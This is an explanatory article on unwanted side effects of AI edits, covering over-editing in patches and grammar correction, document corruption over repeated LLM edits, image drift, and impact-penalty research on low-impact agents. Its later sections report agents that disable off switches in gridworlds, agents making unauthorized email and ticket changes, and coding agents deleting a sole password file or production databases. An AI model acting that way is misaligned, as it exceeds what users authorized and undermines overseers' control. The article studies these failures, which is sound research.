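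Cutting a patch down afterward can break it. One method undid any block of changes that wasn't needed to pass the agent's tests and the project's existing tests. It removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the patches stopped working. Luo and colleagues found that simpler shrinking methods, including prompts, reduced the number of solved issues by 49 to 217 across four repair systems. They got better results by training a small model to rewrite finished patches. The average patch went from 242% more changes than the developer's to 4% more, and the systems solved as many issues as before or up to 42 more.

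### Minimal and fluent corrections in prose

Researchers in automatic grammar correction distinguish two standards. Under the *minimal-edit* standard, a system corrects grammar, spelling and punctuation and otherwise keeps the writer's wording. Under the *fluency* standard, it may reword whole sentences to make them sound natural. A minimal edit of "She have went to market for buy fruits" is "She has gone to the market to buy fruit". A fluent rewrite might be "She's out getting some fruit", which is good English but counts as over-editing if the writer only wanted the errors fixed.

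According to *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), language models given a simple instruction such as "Correct the grammatical errors" systematically over-correct, even when the prompt includes worked examples. They replace words with synonyms, polish the style and rephrase correct clauses. The studies it cites for this claim are from 2023, but later work still treats over-correction as unsolved. One likely cause is that the instruction gives a goal without stating which edits are allowed.

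Tests of minimal editing penalize this behavior heavily. As *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains, they count a wrong change as worse than a missed error. Precision P is the share of a system's edits that are correct, and recall R is the share of the errors that it fixes. The usual score combines them with more weight on precision:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

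Suppose an essay has 20 errors. A cautious system makes 12 edits, 10 of them correct, and an eager one makes 36 edits, 18 of them correct.

| System | Precision | Recall | Equal weighting (F₁) | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Eager | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The eager system fixes nearly twice as many errors and scores slightly higher when precision and recall are weighted equally, but it scores far lower on F₀.₅. Returning the essay unchanged scores 0 because it fixes nothing. But when a single sentence has no errors, returning it unchanged is correct. A grammar corrector therefore has to detect when no edit is needed, unlike a model repairing a program that fails its tests.

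*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes comparing several corrected versions of the same text and keeping only the edits that enough of them share, which requires no further training. Most versions will probably fix "have went", while each may choose a different synonym for "market", so the vote tends to keep the fix and drop the rewording. Raising the threshold preserves more of the original, but it can also discard the fix for a subtle error that only a few versions caught.

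Prose has no equivalent of a program's tests. As with reference images, a good edit that differs from the reference corrections counts as a mistake. The references also don't cover everything a careless change can damage. A model proofreading a lease might change "the tenant may renew" to "the tenant will renew". Both versions are grammatical, but the second turns a right into an obligation.

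## Repeated edits and accumulated damage

Side effects accumulate when each output becomes the next input. The next time someone asks for a correction to the lease, the model starts from the version with "will renew" in it. Nothing in the file shows that the word was once "may", so the model will probably preserve the mistake, and it may add another.

Suppose each edit keeps 98.5% of the content it should leave alone, and every part of that content is equally likely to be damaged each time. After n edits, the surviving share is 0.985ⁿ, which is 93% after 5 edits, 86% after 10 and 74% after 20. In a 3,000-word document, one edit would damage about 45 words, which a reader could easily miss, but 20 edits would damage nearly 800.

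The same average can come from a very different pattern. Suppose each edit has a 5% chance of ruining 30% of what is left and otherwise does no harm. On average, each edit still keeps 98.5% of what is left, and 74% of the original survives 20 edits. But about 36% of documents would be undamaged, while another 38% would lose 30% in a single edit. A user who tried one edit and found nothing wrong would learn little about the damage the next 19 might cause.

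### DELEGATE-52

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage in text. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, Python code, crystallography, recipes and music notation. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and five to ten editing tasks.

Every task comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one task, the model splits a charity's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so the benchmark needs no reference answers. A workflow chains ten such round trips, for a total of 20 edits, and the model makes each edit in a new session with no memory of earlier ones.

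A program written for each domain scores the result by extracting the document's content and comparing it with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g is a serious error. Laban and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4 as a judge. On the harder comparisons, where the two versions had similar lengths, its ratings correlated with these scores at only 0.47, partly because a damaged document can still look much like the original.

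The table shows six of the 19 language models, with scores out of 100. The last column gives the share of workflows in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Workflows with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
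| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The top three models, which were frontier models when the paper came out in April 2026, lost 25% on average, and all 19 models lost 50% on average. Early scores did not reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. Results also varied widely by domain. In Python, 17 of the 19 models preserved the files almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 points in only 11 of the 52 domains.

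A loss of 25% over 20 edits averages about 1.4% per edit, close to the rate in the simple example, but the damage was very uneven. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss for every model. Between these large losses, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. The stronger models did better mainly because they made large errors later and less often. Their errors were also harder to spot. Missing content made up at least 70% of the damage by the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only about a quarter of the damage by the two Claude models. The rest of the Claude models' damage was content that was still there but wrong, so the document's length gave little warning.

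The loss also slowed down. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing content at the rate of the first two edits, it would have finished at about 56 points instead of 71.5. Repetition probably explains part of the slowdown, since most environments have fewer than ten tasks and the later rounds reuse earlier ones. When Laban and colleagues repeated a single task throughout, GPT-5.4 finished at 87 points, compared with 67 when the tasks varied. Twenty different edits might therefore do more damage than the main results suggest. In workflows extended to 100 edits, GPT-5.4 fell to 59 points and was still declining.

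These figures come from a demanding simulation in which nobody checks the document between edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes it as a controlled evaluation, part of an effort to understand the gap between benchmark performance and certain real-world tasks. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o has a final score of 15, and GPT-5.4, which came 16 months later, has a final score of 72.

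### Would a model that skipped the edits score well?

A model that returned every document unchanged would score a perfect 100, because the score depends only on whether the original comes back. Laban and colleagues guard against this partly by using only tasks that transform the existing content, so a model can't just add a section and then delete it.

GPT-5.4 reviewed 12,409 individual edits to check whether the models had attempted them. It found that the models had carried out all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of cases, while only 3.0% of the results were unchanged, empty or unrelated to the task. Even in the lowest-scoring round trips, the models had attempted 82% of the edits, so low scores mostly reflect mistakes rather than refusals.

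However, the models carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7% of the edits. A half-finished edit is usually easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models did. The score also does not penalize a model for doing nothing, so each new model needs the same check. Laban and colleagues warn that using the score as a training reward could teach a model to skip the edits, much as the badly balanced rewards described earlier taught image editors to copy their input.

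### Tools, document size and distractor files

In the main test, models had to write out every changed file in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. The tools lowered the models' final scores by about six points on average, and by three for GPT-5.4. With the tools, the models processed two to five times as much input and still tended to rewrite whole files. GPT-4.1 ran code for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. The tools were basic and none was made for applying patches, so this result is weak evidence about how well patching works.

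Longer documents were damaged more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91 points for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 for documents of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 0.7 points after two edits and by 3.6 after 20.

Each environment also includes 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which cover a related topic but are irrelevant to the task. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but it raised the four GPT models' scores by three to eight points after 20 edits. A short test would therefore underestimate the effects of both length and distractor files.

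### Drift over ten image edits

Laban and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test with six photographs and nine image editors. The best editors finished with only 28 to 30 points, but it is unfair to compare these scores with the text results. If an editor repaints a photograph in the style of Van Gogh and then has to turn it back in a new session, even a perfect editor would have to invent the exact leaves and faces, because the painting no longer contains them. Also, half of the score is SSIM, which is sensitive to small shifts.

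Other benchmarks use edits that build on each other, as a user's would. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny, 2026) introduced LME-Bench, which has 100 sessions of ten edits each. GPT-4o judges every turn. A session counts as successful up to a given turn only if every edit so far followed its instruction and was consistent with the picture before it. It counts as collapsed once two turns in a row look degraded.

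| Editor | Successful to turn 3 | To turn 5 | To turn 8 | To turn 10 | Collapsed by turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 0% |
| Nano Banana | 67% | 66% | 63% | 56% | 0% |
| FLUX.2 klein base | 92% | 52% | 29% | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 98% | 43% | 8% | 3% | 55% |
| GPT Image 1 | 82% | 48% | 9% | 1% | 69% |

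For some editors, failures speed up as the session goes on. Qwen-Image-Edit got through the first three edits in 98 of the 100 sessions, but through all five in only 43. In MSE-Bench, an older test with five edits per session, its success rates were 97%, 91%, 72%, 52% and 24%. Zhao and colleagues think this happens because editors train on clean pictures but then have to edit their own flawed outputs, and each flaw makes the next input less like the training data.

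LME-Bench compares each picture with the one before, so a face could change slightly at every turn without any single change looking wrong. The high scores of GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro therefore don't prove that the tenth picture still matches the first. Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACEdit* that every LME-Bench session begins with a global edit, such as a new art style, so comparing later pictures with the source can't separate drift from requested changes.

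Dorfman and colleagues' own benchmark, EdiVal-10, uses only local edits so that they can compare the result with the original. It has 252 chains of ten edits to real photographs, and each chain sets aside one or two objects that no instruction may change. After ten edits, FLUX.2 klein 9B scored 3.31 out of 5 for following the instructions and 3.03 for keeping everything else the same. Dorfman and colleagues did not test GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro or any other commercial editor.

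*MTEdit* (2026) includes closed commercial models in an eight-turn test and reports that most methods, including closed ones, drift more as the turns go on. For example, flaws are noticeable in the sky by the eighth turn. *Omni IIE Bench* (2026) reports that all eight models tested preserve the background substantially worse in sequences than in single edits.

### Compression loss and semantic drift

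A picture edited ten separate times usually passes through the autoencoder ten times, losing some fine detail each time. Repeated edits can also cause *semantic drift*, a change in what the picture shows, as when a face gradually becomes someone else's or the letters on a sign change. Drift occurs because the editing network redraws the scene slightly differently each time. The autoencoder's compression can contribute, because once a label is too blurred to read, the network has to fill in the letters without a legible original.

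Asking an editor to change nothing, again and again, reveals both kinds of damage without any requested edits to confuse them with. *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026) reports that this produces color noise, whitening, loss of detail and ambiguous content. If zₖ is the latent after turn k, the total drift after K turns is the sum of the individual steps:

z_K − z₀ = (z₁ − z₀) + (z₂ − z₁) + … + (z_K − z_{K−1})

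An ideal editor would make every bracket zero. How fast real errors add up depends on their direction. Kontext's autoencoder caused an error of roughly 7 brightness levels in one pass. If each turn added an error of about that size, and the errors were random and independent, ten turns would produce a typical error of about 22 levels. If the errors always pointed the same way, as when an editor makes every picture slightly yellower, the total would be about 70.

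Passing the latent directly to the next turn, instead of decoding and re-encoding it, avoids the compression loss. Dorfman and colleagues do this when they train their editor on chains of its own edits. Although this training leaves out compression loss, it greatly reduced drift in their tests, which suggests that much of the damage comes from the editing network and not from compression. An app could also store the latent between edits, but that would stop helping once the user cropped or retouched the picture in another program.

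Dorfman and colleagues also noticed that quality can hold up over long sequences when each edit replaces both the subject and the background. Damage builds up in content that the editor reproduces many times, and these sequences contain little such content.

### What Ideogram and OpenAI say

Ideogram released version 4.6 on November 19, 2026, and says that the model's edits leave the rest of the image untouched "edit after edit". It cites a ranking of multi-step editing by Rapidata, an outside evaluator, in which Ideogram 4.6 came first with 1,892 points, ahead of Ideogram 4.5 with 1,866 and Seedream 5.5 with 1,805. The margins of error are about 30 points, so the ranking doesn't clearly separate the two Ideogram versions. It also compares editors only with each other and doesn't measure how much of the original image survives.

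The company makes a more specific claim about Precise Edit, a tool that works with version 4.5. According to Ideogram's *The Precise Edit Upgrade*, the user chooses a window, the model edits only that part, and every pixel outside it is returned unchanged. In one example, a window of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels covers a handbag in a photograph of 4,016 by 6,016, so about 96% of the picture never goes through the model. Anyone can check the claim by comparing the pixels outside the window in the two files.

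OpenAI is more cautious, and warns in its guide to GPT Image 2.5 that repeated edits can still change details the user meant to keep. It advises repeating the list of things to preserve at every turn, inspecting each result, and testing whole sequences of edits as well as single steps. LME-Bench partly supports OpenAI's claim of progress, since GPT Image 2 did far better on it than GPT Image 1. But neither LME-Bench nor EdiVal-10 covers GPT Image 2.5 or 2.6, or any version of Ideogram.

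### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest protection is to keep the original. One way to use it is to show it to the editor at every turn, next to the latest version. When Dorfman and colleagues tried this with their trained editor, its preservation score rose from 3.85 to 4.08, but its instruction-following score fell from 3.38 to 2.80. The editor had started undoing earlier edits. For example, a stool it had painted yellow at the third turn was blue again by the sixth. The original doesn't show the editor which differences the user asked for.

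Another option is to apply all the edits to the original at once, so that the picture goes through the model only once. Dorfman and colleagues use this idea in training. While their editor works through ten edits in sequence, a second model receives the original and the full list of instructions, and guides the editor toward what a single combined edit would produce. When they also gave this second model the editor's previous output, the preservation score fell from 3.85 to 2.81, which is lower than with no extra training.

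When a user combines edits, the model may miss some items on a long list. Running the list again produces a new picture, so the glasses that the user approved at the third turn may come back with different frames. Combining edits also conflicts with OpenAI's advice to request one change at a time and pass each output into the next edit. Working that way makes mistakes easier to find but adds a pass through the model for every change.

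DELEGATE-52 allows a rough comparison, for text, between combining edits and making them separately. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, tasks that needed one kind of operation, such as sorting, scored 94.0 on average, and tasks that combined five scored 82.6. Five separate round trips at 94% each would leave about 73%. By this estimate, combining edits makes each request harder but does less damage overall. This assumes that five separate tasks are equivalent to one complex task, which nobody has tested.

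Patching avoids both problems when the edit is local, because the unchanged part never goes through the model and earlier edits stay in place. Ideogram's window does this for images, and a text patch does it for a contract. Patching protects less in a task like splitting a ledger into several files, where almost every line has to move. Laban and colleagues found that such reorganization was among the hardest kinds of task for GPT-5.2.

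An automatic form of patching, from the 2024 editor Emu Edit, restores any pixel that has hardly changed since the previous turn. On EdiVal-10, it reduced the LPIPS distance between FLUX.2 klein's background and the original from 0.351 to 0.264. But it undoes faint parts of the requested change along with faint side effects, and in one test it left pale, blocky patches on a wall. It also offers little protection in a global edit, where nearly every pixel should change.

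Training can make the editor itself more stable. Dorfman and colleagues' method raised FLUX.2 klein's preservation score after ten edits from 3.03 to 3.85 without reducing instruction following. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit on pictures it had degraded by repeatedly trying to leave them unchanged. They trained it both to keep a degraded picture as it was and to edit one as well as it would have edited the clean original.

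| Training | Successful to turn 10 | Collapsed by turn 10 | Single-edit score (ImgEdit, out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 55% | 4.51 |
| Both exercises | 44% | 2% | 4.49 |
| Only keeping pictures unchanged | 0% | 80% | 4.33 |
| Only making edits | 49% | 6% | 3.88 |

Training the editor only to leave pictures unchanged was worse than no training. Training it only on editing gave the most successful sessions, but it began to make unrequested changes, and its score on single edits fell. The benefit also depends on the test. The same method raised FLUX.2 klein base from 12% to 38% on LME-Bench, but on EdiVal-10, which compares the result with the original, its preservation score rose only from 1.08 to 1.29 out of 5.

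Saved versions are especially useful for text because most of the damage happens in a few large steps. If a program compares each new version with the previous one, the user can discard a bad edit and try again without losing the earlier work. The program has to compare content as well as length. For instance, after a model splits a ledger into files, the files should contain the same number of entries as the original ledger and add up to the same total.

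## Agents that avoid side effects, and the risk that they do nothing

A robot that breaks a vase can't undo the damage the way a user can restore a saved version of a document. Researchers were studying such side effects in robots and other agents several years before InstructPix2Pix. An *agent* here is a program that chooses one action after another to earn as much reward as it can.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. A footnote connects this difficulty to the frame problem. The paper suggests penalizing change in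 general, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to be harmful than useful.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from a more extreme case, in which a very powerful AI could meet its goal of filtering spam by shutting down the internet. They want to limit the AI's impact on the world, rather than list everything it must not do, so that it filters a few more messages and otherwise leaves things alone.

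### Reward minus a penalty for change

Both papers discuss an *impact penalty*, which lowers an agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the current state of the world, b is the *baseline* state that s is compared with, and d measures how far s deviates from b. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against the task.

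Suppose a robot can take a short route through a room full of vases, take a detour, or stay where it is. The short route is worth 6 points and causes a deviation of 1.2. The detour is worth 4 and causes a deviation of 0.2. Staying put is worth 0 and causes none.

| λ | Short route | Detour | Staying put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | Short route |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 0 | Short route |
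| 10 | −6 | 2 | 0 | Detour |
| 25 | −24 | −1 | 0 | Staying put |

The detour beats the short route when 4 − 0.2λ > 6 − 1.2λ, which means λ > 2. It beats staying put when 4 − 0.2λ > 0, which means λ < 20. The robot therefore takes the detour only if λ is between 2 and 20. With a lower weight it goes past the vases, and with a higher one it stays put.

That range shrinks quickly as the detour's deviation increases. With a deviation of 0.7, the detour wins only for λ between 4 and about 5.7. A designer who started at 9 and lowered λ to 6 and then to 3 would see the robot stay put at 9 and 6, then take the short route at 3. If the deviation is 0.8 or more, the detour doesn't win at any value of λ.

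Armstrong and Levinstein give a similar warning about lowering the weight until the AI starts to act. The designer might lower it a million times with no result, and the next reduction might lead straight to dangerous behavior. They also suspect that there may be no safe range. People might report and discuss the fact that the AI had acted, and this could affect economic policy or the future of AI. If the AI can predict this, every action has a large impact.

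*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the agent runs. It limits how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run by using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that can guarantee a limit on an error rate. This doesn't guarantee good outcomes, so someone still has to check how much of its work the agent finishes.

### Choosing a baseline

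The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent using this baseline would resist all change, including natural changes and changes made by people.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) includes a small test of this. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer while the agent heads for a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

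The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar baseline, a world in which nobody succeeded in turning the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they suggest sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

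An inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In another of their tests, a vase moves toward the end of a conveyor belt, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent loses points at every later step. The agent can score higher by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the 50 points.

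Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent offsetting. It is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once.

| Baseline | State used for comparison at step t | Possible failure |
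|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | Taking the sushi away from the customer |
| Inaction | t steps of doing nothing from s₀ | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | One step of doing nothing from sₜ₋₁ | Failing to prevent a delayed side effect |

The last failure occurs because some effects take time. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline already includes its breaking. Researchers therefore simulate the future from both the current state and the baseline, with the agent doing nothing in each simulation.

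That doesn't catch every case, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent on its way to the store opens the front door, and wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent closes the door. The simulation predicts the broken vase, so the agent receives the full penalty when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the default outcome is a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. An ordinary inaction baseline, in which the vase stays intact, would give the agent a reason to close the door.

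Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is useful. Lindner and colleagues distinguish undoing a step toward the goal, such as opening the door, from undoing the result that made the task worth doing, such as saving the vase. The baselines above either allow both or prevent both. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the agent should keep receiving a reward as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward could outweigh later side effects, that some tasks have no clear end, and that the agent would gain by preventing anyone from switching it off.

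All of this assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that spilling coffee in the car counts as no damage compared with a crash. A known safe policy, such as following the road, would be a better baseline, but someone has to design it for each kind of task.

### Measuring the deviation

Counting the things that have changed is easy, but it treats moving a box across the floor the same as wedging it permanently in a corner. Several researchers instead measure what the agent can still do afterward. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

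R(x, y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The discount γ is a number such as 0.99. A state ten steps away then has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach has 0.

An obvious measure is unreachability, 1 − R(s, b), which is high when the agent can't get back to the baseline. But it takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette is then at the maximum already, so setting the kitchen on fire costs it nothing more. *Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging the loss over all possible states:

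d(s, b) = (1 / |S|) · Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

|S| is the number of states, and x runs over all of them. Take an invented world with ten states, all of them reachable from the baseline, and ignore the discount. If pushing a box to the right puts two states out of reach, the penalty is 0.2. If pushing it into a corner puts six out of reach, the penalty is 0.6. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases if neither push could be reversed.

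*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), by Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, and the agent pays for changing how well it could do on them:

total reward = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted amount of extra reward i that the agent could collect after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The extra rewards can be random. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves vases harder to achieve, probably including the designer's actual goal.

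AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent about to be switched off can disable the switch, doing so would increase its ability to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also impede changes that people would welcome.

The formula also shows that a small increase in the penalty can stop an agent from working. In the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal is worth 1 point and ends the session. After that the agent can't earn any of the extra rewards, so every Qᵢ(s, a) is 0 and the fraction equals 1. The total reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, this total is negative, and the agent never reaches the goal.

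Lindner and colleagues describe a more general cause of inaction. In a chaotic world, small movements can change the weather weeks later, so a penalty may treat every action as a huge deviation. The agent then does nothing unless λ is so small that the penalty no longer prevents real damage. Predicting consequences more accurately makes the problem worse, because the agent can foresee more of them.

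Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing probabilities instead of exact futures. They would describe the world by millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values, the penalty is

max |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

where the maximum is over all the combinations. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, whose choice of apricots over biscuits ends up deciding a very close election. The effect is enormous, but nobody could have predicted its direction, so the probabilities barely change and the impact counts as low. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put this idea into practice.

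A penalty on the amount of change can also treat harmful and harmless changes alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Adjusting λ doesn't help, since a high value makes the AI shut the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste.

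### Tests in small gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a third world where the agent has to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. They scaled the results so that 1 means the desired behavior and 0 means the bad behavior each world tests for. In the table, "high" means results they describe as good or nearly optimal. The measures in the table use a discount.

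| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, starting state | 0 | High | High |
| Relative reachability, inaction | High | 0 | High |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | High | High | High |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | High | High | 0 |

In the first two worlds, a badly chosen penalty did worse than no penalty. The stepwise baseline did well with either relative reachability or attainable utility. But for every combination, the researchers picked the weight that scored best on a measure of true performance hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward, so these results show what a penalty can achieve with the right weight but don't show how to find that weight.

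Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small worlds, and it got the best possible outcome in all of them. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed in two, disabling an off switch in one and putting a rescued vase back on its belt in the other. AUP had a perfect model of each world and planned nine steps ahead, but a version without a model failed the off-switch test. The agent in that test can't both reach its goal and leave the switch alone, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished.

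Krakovna and colleagues (2020) chose the weight differently. Their agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to do tasks it might be given later, but only those that would still be possible if it had done nothing. They gave this extra reward the largest weight at which the agent still earned its full reward for the current task. This prevents inaction without using a hidden score, but it works only if the task reward reliably shows when the task is done.

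With exact calculations, this agent caused no side effects and never took the sushi, but it took the sushi every time when the baseline was removed. In a puzzle with three boxes, which was too large for exact calculation, an approximate version caused about one side effect per session, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

### Larger worlds in SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) created a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make cells on a grid live or die. The agent earns points for creating or removing patterns, or just has to reach an exit. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its reward, and the researchers measure afterward how much it has disturbed them. They penalized the agent by λ for each cell that differed from the starting state.

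| Task | λ | Share of task done | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, static world | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Creating patterns, changing world | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Removing patterns, changing world | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the static world, a weight of 1.0 cut damage by 40% with little loss of performance. In the changing worlds, the agents that did the least damage did almost none of their task, much like the image editor that learned to return its input. None of the settings tested was useful for the exit task. A weight of only 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7%, while damage rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

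The starting-state baseline also led the agent to interfere with its environment. Some SafeLife worlds contain generators that keep producing yellow patterns at random. On the removal task, a weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance to these patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent could lower its penalty by destroying new patterns.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with a single extra reward function that a neural network had derived from random exploration. When creating patterns in a changing world, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent without a penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. The researchers think the penalty may have guided the agents toward useful behavior while they were still learning, although a penalty can't improve the best possible score on a task.

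AUP did less well on the other tasks. In a static world with many green patterns, it caused 63% of the side effects but earned less reward. On a removal task, it prevented only a quarter of the side effects, and the simple penalty on changed cells prevented far more, though it earned less reward. The researchers scored most of these agents on the same levels they had trained on. They also tried a range of weights on one of the easier tasks. The agent was more cautious at 0.5 than at the usual 0.1, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

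### Unrequested actions by language-model agents

Language-model agents can now send email, edit calendars and run commands on a user's computer. Tests of their side effects usually compare what an agent did with what the user authorized, instead of measuring how far the world has moved from a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks. If W is the set of changes the agent made and A is the set the user authorized, including necessary bookkeeping, then

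unauthorized changes = W \ A

which means everything in W that is not in A. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. An agent that also comments on the linked internal ticket has made an unauthorized change, even if the comment is helpful. A program checks the log of changes, so no judge model is involved.

Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change, and people outside the simulated workplace would have seen about half of these cases. The table shows six of the models. The calculation for the last row assumes that none of the clearly worded tasks is complete at the start.

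| Model | Goal met | Runs with an unauthorized change | Acted on an ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |
| An agent that never acts | 22.4% | 0% | 0% |

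GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in three times as many runs. These models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the results may not hold for current models.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four programming agents on 500 harmless requests. One request was to clean up a folder of five files. Two were trash, but another held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the password file. The paper also cites real cases, including a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased a company's production database and its backup in 2026.

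In a set of paired tests, Claude Code never went beyond the request when the request stated what the agent was allowed to do. Without that statement, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of the tests. Tests that spell out the limits may therefore underestimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, where people rarely list what is off-limits.

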